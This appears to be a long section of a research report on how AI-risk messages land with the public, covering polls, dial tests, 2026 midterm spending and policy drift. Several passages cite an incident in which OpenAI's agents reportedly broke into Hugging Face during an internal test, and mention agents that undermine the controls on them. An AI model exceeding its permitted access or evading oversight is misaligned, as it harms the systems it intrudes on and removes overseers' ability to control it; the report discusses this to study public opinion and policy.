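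The technology founder who wrote the essay thinks real protests follow the same pattern. In February 2026, about 300 people in London attended what was then the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns about extinction risk. A petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. But signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest. The Pennsylvanians also had a specific local project to stop, which would help a campaign on any subject.

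### Why warnings of extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the low score, one of which is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and their existing beliefs. A listener who hears "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may therefore dismiss the message to stop thinking about it.

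People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months is 8 times as large after one year and 512 times as large after three. If people expect AI to improve at a steady pace, a story in which it goes from useful to uncontrollable within a few years will seem absurd.

Finally, people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Most adults have worried about a job and all of them have been teenagers, so job losses and harms to teenagers are easier for them to relate to than an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

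Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. The argument about death looks the weakest. In 2022, about 20 laboratories reported that they could not replicate a classic terror management experiment. None of the newcomers at the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied lowered their estimate of the danger, though people who attend such a talk are probably more willing than most to think about death.

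The argument about growth has some support. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) published in March, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected and only 8% said slower, as one would expect if people underestimate exponential growth. The half who recognize that AI has already surprised them may also be more willing to believe a speaker who says more surprises are coming.

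Making a distant danger feel personal may be harder than the self-reference effect suggests. In an experiment described in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), some of the 1,654 participants read a letter about climate change from an imaginary person or child living in the future, and others read a factual report. The letters did no better than the report at raising support for climate policy or donations to a reforestation charity, and having a child as the writer made no significant difference.

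Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which influenced public opinion even though it was about mass death in a nuclear war. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, a warning of catastrophe can work when listeners know of a real event that resembles it. AI had no well-known event of that kind in October 2025.

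### Replacing the executives with an incident

Engagious tested a full sequence in the summer of 2026, using dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show approval while they listen. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round took place on July 28 and 29 and the second on August 13 and 20. By the second round, the argument went in this order:

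1. Present problems, such as job losses, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. A recent case of an AI system escaping its limits.
3. Future dangers, starting with people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and ending with AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Specific measures the government could take.

In the first round, the reason given for taking catastrophe seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain the difference. Conservatives may have suspected that the executives were exaggerating to promote their products or to get rules that would hurt their rivals. A general dislike of technology executives doesn't obviously explain it, because Musk has been more popular with conservatives than with liberals.

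For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

The story also reminded people of *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make an AI takeover seem like fantasy. In these groups the films seem to have done no harm and may have helped people picture the danger, perhaps because the new script included an admission that it sounded like Hollywood.

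These results are promising but weak. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and it had no control group. It added the incident and the line about Hollywood, but it also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that AI is dehumanizing. By August, there had also been a few more weeks of news about AI. Any of these changes could explain part of the improvement.

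The tests also can't show whether starting with present problems helped, because Engagious didn't compare that order with any other. The story about Hugging Face might have worked just as well in the first sentence.

After hearing the whole argument, conservatives were grudgingly willing to accept government regulation. They distrusted bureaucracy and were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" as an idea. Engagious offered them six:

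- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies must report worrying incidents.
- Companies must have a "kill switch" that turns off AI in a crisis.
- The United States imposes stronger export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centers.

Liberals liked the measures too, but some expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men worried that the measures would restrain the United States but not China, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

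In the first round, participants supported the six measures whether or not they were worried about catastrophe, which complicates the case for starting with present harms. A poll from June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, is consistent with this finding. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The poll asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to produce high agreement, but the partisan gap was small.

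A campaigner who only wants an off switch or incident reports may not need to mention catastrophe, unless mentioning it makes supporters care enough to call their senator. Engagious didn't measure whether it does.

In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, Lieu called it urgent legislation for cases in which an advanced model "has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example.

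### Last place in a ranking

Messages about extinction do reasonably well compared with no message, even though they do badly against messages about other harms. In the experiment on fear and hope, people who read about catastrophic AI risks became more worried than the control group and more supportive of regulation, without first reading about jobs or children. This is consistent with Seismic's ranking, because one of the six themes has to come last in MaxDiff even if all of them are persuasive.

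Another difference is that Seismic asked what would make people act, while most of the experiments on direct warnings measured concern and support for policies. A warning of extinction could therefore change people's opinions without making them act. Jain's survey suggests that this happens, since most voters who expected extinction left AI off their list of top issues.

A forced ranking can also make small differences look large. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports a study from the same month as Seismic's in which people rated 16 AI concerns separately. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control scored highest, but most of the other concerns scored close together, and political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. If the same people had been forced to choose a best and a worst, those closely rated concerns would still have been ranked from first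 to last.

The short messages probably also put extinction at a disadvantage. Everybody understands how a person can lose a job, so one line is enough to convey the problem. Explaining why AI might kill everyone takes several minutes, and a skeptical reader who sees only the conclusion has little reason to choose that message. Seismic's result is therefore more relevant to writing a slogan than to briefing a member of Congress.

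The ranking is now more than a year old, and opinion has changed. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. The Hugging Face incident and the September warnings from AI companies and their former employees came after the March poll.

Trippenbach and colleagues' reasoning suggests that these events could have raised extinction's score. They argue that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They use this to explain the public reaction to Adam Raine's suicide, after which Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply and searches for "AI regulation" also rose. A real case of an AI system escaping its limits should likewise make loss of control easier to imagine.

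The order may not have changed, however. The incident killed nobody, and people have heard new stories about layoffs and chatbots, which would raise the scores of competing messages. Loss of control, the risk the incident illustrates best, was not one of Seismic's six themes. Seismic could learn a good deal fairly cheaply by repeating the test with the same 18 messages plus three about loss of control.

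### An experiment on the order

None of these studies compared the two possible orders. A message experiment could do so with five groups, each reading two passages of about 200 words:

| Group | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrelated topic | Unrelated topic |
| Present harms only | Present harm | Present harm |
| Catastrophe only | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Present harms first | Present harm | Catastrophe |
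| Catastrophe first | Catastrophe | Present harm |

Because everyone would read two passages, no group could do better just by reading more. The last two groups would read the same passages, so any difference between them beyond chance would come from the order. Researchers would need several versions of each passage by different writers, with the present-harm passages divided between jobs and children. To test Engagious' finding properly, half the catastrophe passages could cite the Hugging Face incident and the other half the warnings of company heads.

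Participants would then say how plausible they found the danger and whether they supported particular laws, some aimed at present harms and others at loss of control. They could also sign a real petition. About two months later, the researchers would ask them, without mentioning AI, to name the country's most important problems, and would then repeat the questions about laws.

Comparing the parties determines how many people the experiment needs. Suppose that about half of the participants support a law, and that each group contains *n* Democrats and *n* Republicans. The researchers want to know whether the order matters more to one party than to the other. The standard error of that comparison is

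√(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) = 1/√*n*.

To detect a true difference of size *d* four times in five, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

*n* = (2.8 / *d*)².

For a difference of 5 percentage points, *d* is 0.05 and *n* is about 3,100. With two parties and five groups, that comes to about 31,000 people. Asking about the laws both before and after the passages would cut the total to about 11,000, again assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of answers.

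| Difference between the parties to detect | People needed, asking only afterwards | People needed, asking before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 7,800 | 2,800 |
| 5 points | 31,000 | 11,000 |
| 3 points | 87,000 | 31,000 |

A sensible target for the new experiment would be about 11,000 Democrats and Republicans. Battiston and colleagues recruited about as many and published their plans in advance, but only about 3% of their participants signed a petition. At that rate, the new experiment could measure the effect of the order on signatures to within about 1 percentage point for both parties combined. The margin of error for a difference in that effect between the parties would be about 2 points, which is too wide to be much use when so few people sign.

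If starting with present harms produced the most support in both parties for laws to prevent loss of control, campaigners would have good reason to use that order. If the two orders produced equal support, a speaker could begin with whichever topic suited the occasion. If reading only about catastrophe produced the most support, MIRI would have evidence that talking about other harms weakens the message.

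Starting with present harms may make people more willing to keep listening, but an experiment that makes everyone read both passages would not detect this. Researchers could test it by letting participants stop after the first passage and counting how many go on. If many more continued after reading about jobs than after reading about extinction, jobs should come first in an online video, even if the order made no difference to people who watched to the end.

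## Whether support survives new wording, other messengers and opposing arguments

Most message experiments end a few minutes after people read the message. In a campaign, people then hear a neighbor call the proposal red tape, see a politician they dislike endorse it, and watch an ad claiming that it helps China. Advocates need to know how much support remains after that.

### Nine questions about oversight

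On June 10 and 11, 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about government oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78% across these versions. The institute also found that 86% agreed the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The table adds the opposing arguments and party figures from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording of every question.

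| What respondents supported or preferred | Argument against it in the question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing for national security risks | Government influence over companies, slower American AI | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| Government-led standards over company-led ones | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 67% | 61% |
| Required review over voluntary review | None | 65% | 70% | 62% |
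| A formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, government control | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| A formal review over light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower American innovation | 68% | 76% | 64% |
| A focus on safety review over AI opportunity | Staying ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 74% | 62% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 72% | 72% |
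| Mandatory standards over no regulation | None | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| A guaranteed off switch | None | 86% | 88% | 83% |

The institute concludes that support for oversight persists across framings, and a majority did favor oversight in every question. But support ranged from 59% to 78%, and that 19-point gap can't be attributed to framing alone because the questions also describe different policies. Someone could reasonably want binding standards for AI companies without wanting federal officials to test unreleased models. To measure the effect of wording alone, the institute would have to describe one policy in two ways and show each version to a random half of the sample.

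It says it used split samples for several topics. But its published results list a smaller sample wherever only some people answered a question, and they list none for these eight questions, so everyone probably answered all eight in a row. People who have just endorsed one safety review tend to endorse the next one too.

The institute also says that it paired each option with its strongest objection, but it didn't do so for the two most popular items in the table. The "no regulation" option said that users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, which gives little reason to choose it, and the off-switch question included no objection. When respondents did read an argument against oversight, support was between 59% and 71%.

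Only one survey question, about working with other countries on shared safety standards, included an objection based on China. The opposing argument was that "adversaries like China" would carry on without restrictions. Overall, 55% of respondents supported working together, while Republicans were 49% in favor and 33% against. The mention of China may have lowered support, but many Republicans dislike international agreements anyway.

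An advocacy group wrote these questions and surveyed people who had signed up for online panels. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which has no such stake, found in a nationally representative survey of 1,330 adults that majorities in both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The advocacy group is therefore probably right about the overall direction of opinion, but its exact percentages are less reliable.

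### The partisan gap depends on the question

The institute says that "partisan differences are negligible" and that the widest gap in the survey is 11 points, with 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supporting restrictions on exporting AI to adversaries. But the institute's detailed results contain wider gaps. Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to prefer a formal review to light-touch oversight, and 17 points more likely to prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation.

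The survey included about 350 people from each party. Allowing for weighting, the margin of error on a gap between the parties is about 10 points. The Republicans' 9-point lead on national security testing and the Democrats' 6-point lead on government-led standards could each be due to chance.

The difference between two of the rows is harder to dismiss. Support for national security testing was 9 points higher among Republicans than Democrats, while support for a formal review, which the question compared to the approval of new drugs, was 12 points higher among Democrats. The partisan gap shifted by 21 points between the two questions but overall support changed by only 9, so reporting only the total would hide most of the change.

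The theory behind moral reframing offers one explanation, since national security appeals to loyalty and drug safety to care. Another possible explanation is that Republicans were supporting the administration. The question about national security testing described something the federal government was already doing with AI companies, and 81% of the survey's Republicans approved of the president, compared with 5% of its Democrats. In each party, 72% supported mandatory safety tests when the question mentioned both large-scale harm and adversaries exploiting unsafe American technology, which is weak evidence for putting both reasons in the same sentence.

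Security wording doesn't always appeal more to the right, either. When asked to choose between keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and giving developers the freedom to innovate, 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans chose keeping it from enemies.

### Changing the alternative

The institute's questions about data centers make a better comparison because one option kept the same wording. Respondents first chose between banning new data centers from their community and allowing them with no rules specific to AI, and 57% chose the ban while 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails.

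Support for the ban fell by 19 points among Democrats, 20 among Republicans and 18 among independents. Few message experiments produce a change that large, and this one involved no argument about data centers. The guardrails option did get some of its appeal from its promises of safety requirements, transparency rules and support for workers who lose their jobs.

A ban on AI more powerful than today's systems, to last until research had shown that such systems were safe, lost even more support. While 63% preferred it to no regulation, only 21% preferred it to mandatory guardrails. This is a serious problem for campaigners who want a halt, because an opponent in Congress can always offer guardrails instead. Campaigners can learn little about how they would do in that debate from polls about a halt alone or a halt compared with doing nothing.

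*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another recent poll, in which 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, ran the poll in late September and released it in October under its own name. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, hosts the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) on its website, but that doesn't show that the institute paid for the newer poll.

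| What the pollster asked | Alternative | Share who favored restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it (AI Policy Institute) | Disagree | 82% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI (AI Policy Institute) | No regulation | 63% |
| Oppose companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos) | Support it | 58% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI (AI Policy Institute) | Mandatory guardrails | 21% |

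Campaigners can report that four in five voters want restraint or that four in five don't want a ban, depending on which row they quote. Support in the first row is high partly because of the word "until", which lets voters agree whether they think companies will soon be able to control such systems or never will.

Only 16% of voters in the survey would bar states from regulating AI, and the institute calls preemption the weakest proposal it tested. But the most popular answer, chosen by 50%, was to let states regulate *until* Congress passes a law. Supporters of a federal law that replaces state rules could claim those voters too.

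### Other messengers

Experiments that change only the speaker give less support than one might expect to the assumption, common among campaigners, that a conservative audience needs a conservative speaker.

Brodeur and colleagues showed 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. Good news improved people's view of that effect by almost the same amount whether it came from the scientist (20.4 points on a scale from −100 to +100) or the journalist (20.7 points). Bad news worsened it by 28.4 points from the scientist and 30.4 from the journalist. The messenger clearly affected only one of the outcomes they measured, people's interest in an AI-enabled refrigerator.

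On the same kind of scale, support for regulating AI companies rose by only 5.4 points after bad news, so people can change their minds much more about a fact than about a law.

The two messengers were also very similar. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority. The experiment provides little evidence of how people would respond if the speaker were Bernie Sanders or Steve Bannon.

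Another group of researchers tested presidents. In September 2023 they surveyed 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, some of whom read a summary of intelligence reports about the threat from China. The text attributed the warning to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. A control group read nothing. Everyone then gave their views on four policies:

- more military spending
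- limits on scientific exchange with China
- less trade with China
- financial support for American companies in strategic industries

The researchers tested how warnings from three messengers affected each party's views on four policies. All 24 effects were in the direction of a tougher policy, including those for Democrats who had read Trump's warning and Republicans who had read Biden's. Biden's warning narrowed the gap between the parties on scientific exchange. Trump's may have widened the gap on military spending, but that could be chance. One strong Democrat wrote that they distrusted most of what came from the Trump administration but found this report credible.

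A similar experiment from 2019 suggested the opposite, that a warning from Trump drove the parties further apart. The later researchers think the results differed because both parties had come to see China as a threat by 2023, so even a disliked president was telling people something they already believed.

If that explanation is right, almost anyone could deliver a warning about AI, since worry about AI is common in both parties too. But people still have to believe the speaker, and conservatives in Engagious' dial tests gave little weight to warnings from the heads of AI companies. Also, no participants in the China experiment read a statement from a president saying that the threat was exaggerated.

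### Opposing arguments

In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments in which people read one or more arguments about a public question, such as whether a city should limit its growth. A single argument often changed people's opinions. When people read two opposing arguments of about equal strength, the effects tended to cancel out, and opinion ended up close to that of people who had read nothing.

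An argument's strength mattered more than how often people read it. A weak argument had little effect even when people read it twice, and it could backfire when they also read a strong opposing one. Chong and Druckman judged strength by asking other people beforehand how persuasive each argument was.

Suppose 60% of voters support mandatory testing of AI models. Suppose also that a message about dangerous AI raises support to 68%, and a message about losing to China lowers it to 52%. Support among voters who hear both would be about 60%. A campaigner who had tested only her own message would expect an 8-point gain but see no gain.

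Average support can also stay the same while the parties move apart. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found in 2004 that people who heard both sides of an issue were more likely to take the position that fitted their own values. On AI, hearing opposing messages might raise support for testing by 5 points among Democrats and lower it by 5 among Republicans. If the parties were equal in size and both started at 60%, the average would stay at 60%, but a 10-point partisan gap would open. An experiment in which a message raises support in both parties may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond once they also hear the opposing argument.

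The timing of opposing messages also matters. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman put weeks between the messages and found that most people followed whichever they had heard last. People who had formed a firm opinion at the start were more likely to keep it. An advocate who expects many industry ads in October would do well to get supporters to commit before then, for instance by signing something.

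None of these experiments was about AI. The closest evidence on AI is the New Majority poll, in which support for limits fell by 16 points after respondents considered the threat from China, but they heard only one side. In several of the AI Policy Institute's questions, voters read a sentence or two from each side and still favored oversight by wide margins, which suggests that the argument about red tape is weaker than the argument for testing. However, reading a short, balanced summary is a much weaker test of support than seeing a month of attack ads.

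### Trump's case against slowing down

President Trump makes the opposing argument to Republicans, the audience most inclined to believe him. He says that a slowdown would help China, and *Townhall* has praised him for calling the panic about AI a "hoax". A worried Republican who accepts these claims could conclude that the danger is invented and nobody needs to slow down, or that it is real but China is a greater danger.

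His arguments may have had some effect. In the AP-NORC survey, 54% of Republicans said AI was moving too quickly, which is still a majority but a smaller share than in the earlier YouGov poll. The two surveys are hard to compare, though.

His own position has also been mixed. In June, according to an AI Policy Institute poll question, some White House officials were considering a formal safety review for advanced models, and in September he agreed to hold talks with China about AI risks. A Republican could support testing and still feel she was on the president's side. The institute could measure how much his arguments have changed voters' views by repeating its June questions, starting with the one on required review, which 62% of Republicans preferred at the time.

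### The advertising of 2026

The congressional elections of November 3, 2026 were the first in which wealthy groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. Leading the Future, funded by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules that replace state laws. Public First, which gets much of its money from Anthropic, wants stricter rules. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Federal records show lower totals of $27.9 million for the industry side and $44.4 million for all the committees that favor regulation, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026).

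Both networks support Democrats and Republicans through separate committees, and the committees' names show some moral reframing. Public First uses Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Leading the Future uses Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

The two sides rarely argued with each other in front of general-election voters. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI committees changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), which summarizes Sledge's figures, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

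The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but his loss doesn't show that the argument against regulation won, because attack ads in a primary can be about any subject and most of these voters were choosing between candidates they would have accepted.

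In the autumn, Democratic candidates did more than either network to bring AI to voters' attention. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic ads, costing perhaps $60 million in total, attacked technology companies or promised to hold them accountable. It found two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Most of the new ads linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. A few warned about AI's dangers or promised to protect children.

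Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli article based on reporting by Politico, credits supporters of regulation with turning an abstract fear of extinction into concern about everyday problems such as lost jobs, children's safety and noisy data centers. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, still used extinction in his victory speech to make a point about the rich, saying that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own product might wipe out humanity.

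Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, argues that so many candidates would not have paid for these ads unless their private tests had shown that the ads worked. That is reasonable, but the tests would have compared how well ads helped beat a Republican, and an ad can do that without making anyone want safer AI.

Democrats also ran an ad in North Carolina attacking the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having the support of an AI committee. In the experiments it hardly mattered who delivered a message, but the experiments didn't include ads about who had paid for it. An opponent could attack Public First's candidates in the same way, since an AI company funds them too.

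Candidates backed by industry money didn't reliably make the industry's case. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he came out in favor of state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said AI could cure cancer but could also "destroy our kids".

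### What the midterm results show

| Group | Result by November 6 or soon after |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 41 of 48 candidates elected, with two races uncalled; lost all three competitive general-election races it chose |
| Public First | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which attack politicians friendly to the AI industry | All of the candidates they targeted lost |
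| Opponents of local data centers | Won 40 of 41 ballot measures |

Leading the Future has the best win record in the table because it gave to many candidates in safe seats, but its side did badly in close races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election.

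Gage describes the record of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance as 11 for 11, but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so together they beat ten candidates. She warns that most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many of them would have lost anyway.

Public First's results help separate the two explanations, because it supported candidates of both parties for the same reason. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, the Republicans it backed should have done reasonably well. Gage lists four of its Democrats who won and four of its Republicans who lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska as the exception. The results followed party much more closely than AI policy.

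CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump and reports that voters who thought the economy was bad supported Democrats. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, the Democrat Annie Andrews unexpectedly beat Senator Darline Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline". However, voters there had the same complaints about prices and tariffs as voters elsewhere.

In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. In June, only 6% of voters had put AI among their two most important issues. The gap need not mean that AI suddenly became more salient, because NBC asked about AI by name and let voters call any number of issues a major factor. NBC also asked about AI and data centers together, and many people oppose data centers because of the electricity and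 water they use.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a data center in their area voted for Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. So months of Democratic ads had not made data centers popular on the right, but they also had not given many Republicans a reason to vote for Democrats. A Republican politician could conclude that it is safe to ignore the subject, at least until a primary opponent raises it.

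The local ballot measures are better evidence than any of the races, because voters could oppose a data center without voting against their party. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Cato favors free markets and dislikes such bans, but the point is fair, because forty victories in ten states, about half of them in Ohio, don't show how the whole country would vote.

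They also gave voters a choice much like the AI Policy Institute's first question about data centers, in which the ban won by 57% to 21%. Few residents could vote for a data center whose owner had to test its AI systems and retrain local workers. If companies start offering that, the results of the institute's second question suggest they will win some of these votes and Republicans will be the first to support the data centers. In June, 54% of Republicans preferred the regulated data center to a ban, while Democrats were evenly split, with 44% for each.

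## How a framing changes the policies that follow

Opponents of local data centers won nearly all their ballot measures in November 2026, but a zoning rule doesn't require anyone to test an AI model. Safety campaigners who joined those fights because the topic was popular may have helped win votes that did little about the risk they care about most. That would be an example of policy drift, a change in what a campaign asks for or gets, caused by the framing it used to win support.

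Policy drift can happen in three ways:

- New allies bring their own demands. A safety group that campaigns with unions against layoffs may end up asking for a shorter working week as well as tests of AI models.
- Lawmakers pass the easiest measure that fits the framing. A senator who promised to protect children from chatbots can vote for an age check and move on to another subject.
- Advocates adjust their aims to keep the coalition together. A group whose Republican allies dislike new agencies may stop asking for one, and a few years later its staff may sincerely believe they never needed it.

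Drift isn't always a loss, since allies sometimes have better ideas. Drift matters most to people who think only a few measures would prevent a catastrophe.

### What each framing supports

Six measures could directly help prevent loss of control: testing before release, incident reports, outside audits, whistleblower protection, the ability to shut a system down, and limits on training. The table lists the measures each framing naturally supports and separates those that would also reduce loss of control from those that mostly would not.

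| Framing | Would also reduce loss of control | Mostly would not |
|---|---|---|
| National security and China | Testing for weapons and hacking, incident reports, protection of model weights, emergency shutdown powers | More military AI, faster permits for data centers, studies of Chinese models |
| Jobs | Whistleblower protection | Layoff reports, retraining, automation taxes, a public stake in AI companies |
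| Children | Testing before release, audits, whistleblower protection, liability | Age checks, parental controls, bans on sexual chatbots |
| Human dignity | Human decisions in war and in court, limits on training superintelligence | Bans on AI companions, labels on chatbots |
| Loss of control | All six measures | Breaking up AI companies, if voters think the problem is who owns AI |
| Extinction | Limits on training, shutdown capability, a treaty | Declarations that create no duties |

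How lawmakers write a measure affects which risks it covers and when it applies. A test of whether a model helps someone make nerve gas doesn't show whether the model would resist a shutdown, although the same laboratory could run both tests if it had access to the model. A law that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

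Limits on training are the hardest of the six policies to justify with arguments about another topic. A parent can explain why a chatbot needs an audit, but it is much less obvious why protecting her son requires restricting how companies train their next model. Campaigners who would accept tests and audits therefore risk fairly little by talking about children or security, while those who want a halt risk losing their main demand.

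The jobs framing is the least connected to loss of control, and some of its remedies could increase that risk. In June 2026 Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock, payable in shares. The shares would go into a fund that could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Voters who received those payments would have a reason to oppose any safety rule that made the companies less valuable.

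### Security: two institutes change their names

In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies. Britain went first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised that the institute's work "won't change". In the same announcement, the government gave the institute a new team and told it to avoid two subjects.

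On June 3, 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | Safety as a stated purpose |
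| Kept | Research on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and dangers from the models themselves | Voluntary agreements with developers; tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse | Studies of rivals' AI and of international competition; resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation |

The British announcement described criminals and hostile groups misusing AI but didn't mention loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that Britain could not ignore them. He added that other programs in his department were dealing with bias. Kyle (2025) told Parliament the same day that the new name better reflected the priorities the institute's staff had "always focused on". The security framing seems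 to have changed how the government described the institute to the public more than what the institute planned to study. The OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, still describes the institute's work as covering both safety and security.

The American statement didn't mention loss of control either, and it told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Read strictly, that would rule out a danger until somebody had demonstrated it, and MIRI thinks it will be too late by then. Chris MacKenzie was more optimistic. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, he described the change as continuing the institute's "core mission under a new name".

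He turned out to be partly right. The center has kept working on chemical weapons, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a new 600-question test of how models handle chemistry requests that could be harmless or dangerous. But the center has also returned to loss of control. With two security agencies, it issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instructions and undermine the controls on them. Under these practices, companies should shut down the behavior, confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The center's parent institute presented the practices as progress on a White House plan from July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face incident, so the security framing did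 leave room for work on loss of control.

The center is weak for other reasons. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the arrangement will let politicians hide findings, though others think it could bring the center more attention and money.

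The center has another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The name doesn't mean it now focuses on machines smarter than humans.

Both governments used the security framing, so it can't by itself explain the difference between the two institutes. The British institute has far more money, and its minister told Parliament to take dangers from the models themselves seriously.

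American policy on AI testing is a clearer example of lawmakers and officials choosing the easiest measure that fits. In June 2026 Trump created a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. By August the White House had finished a framework for testing how well those models can hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House still hadn't released the framework to the public in September.

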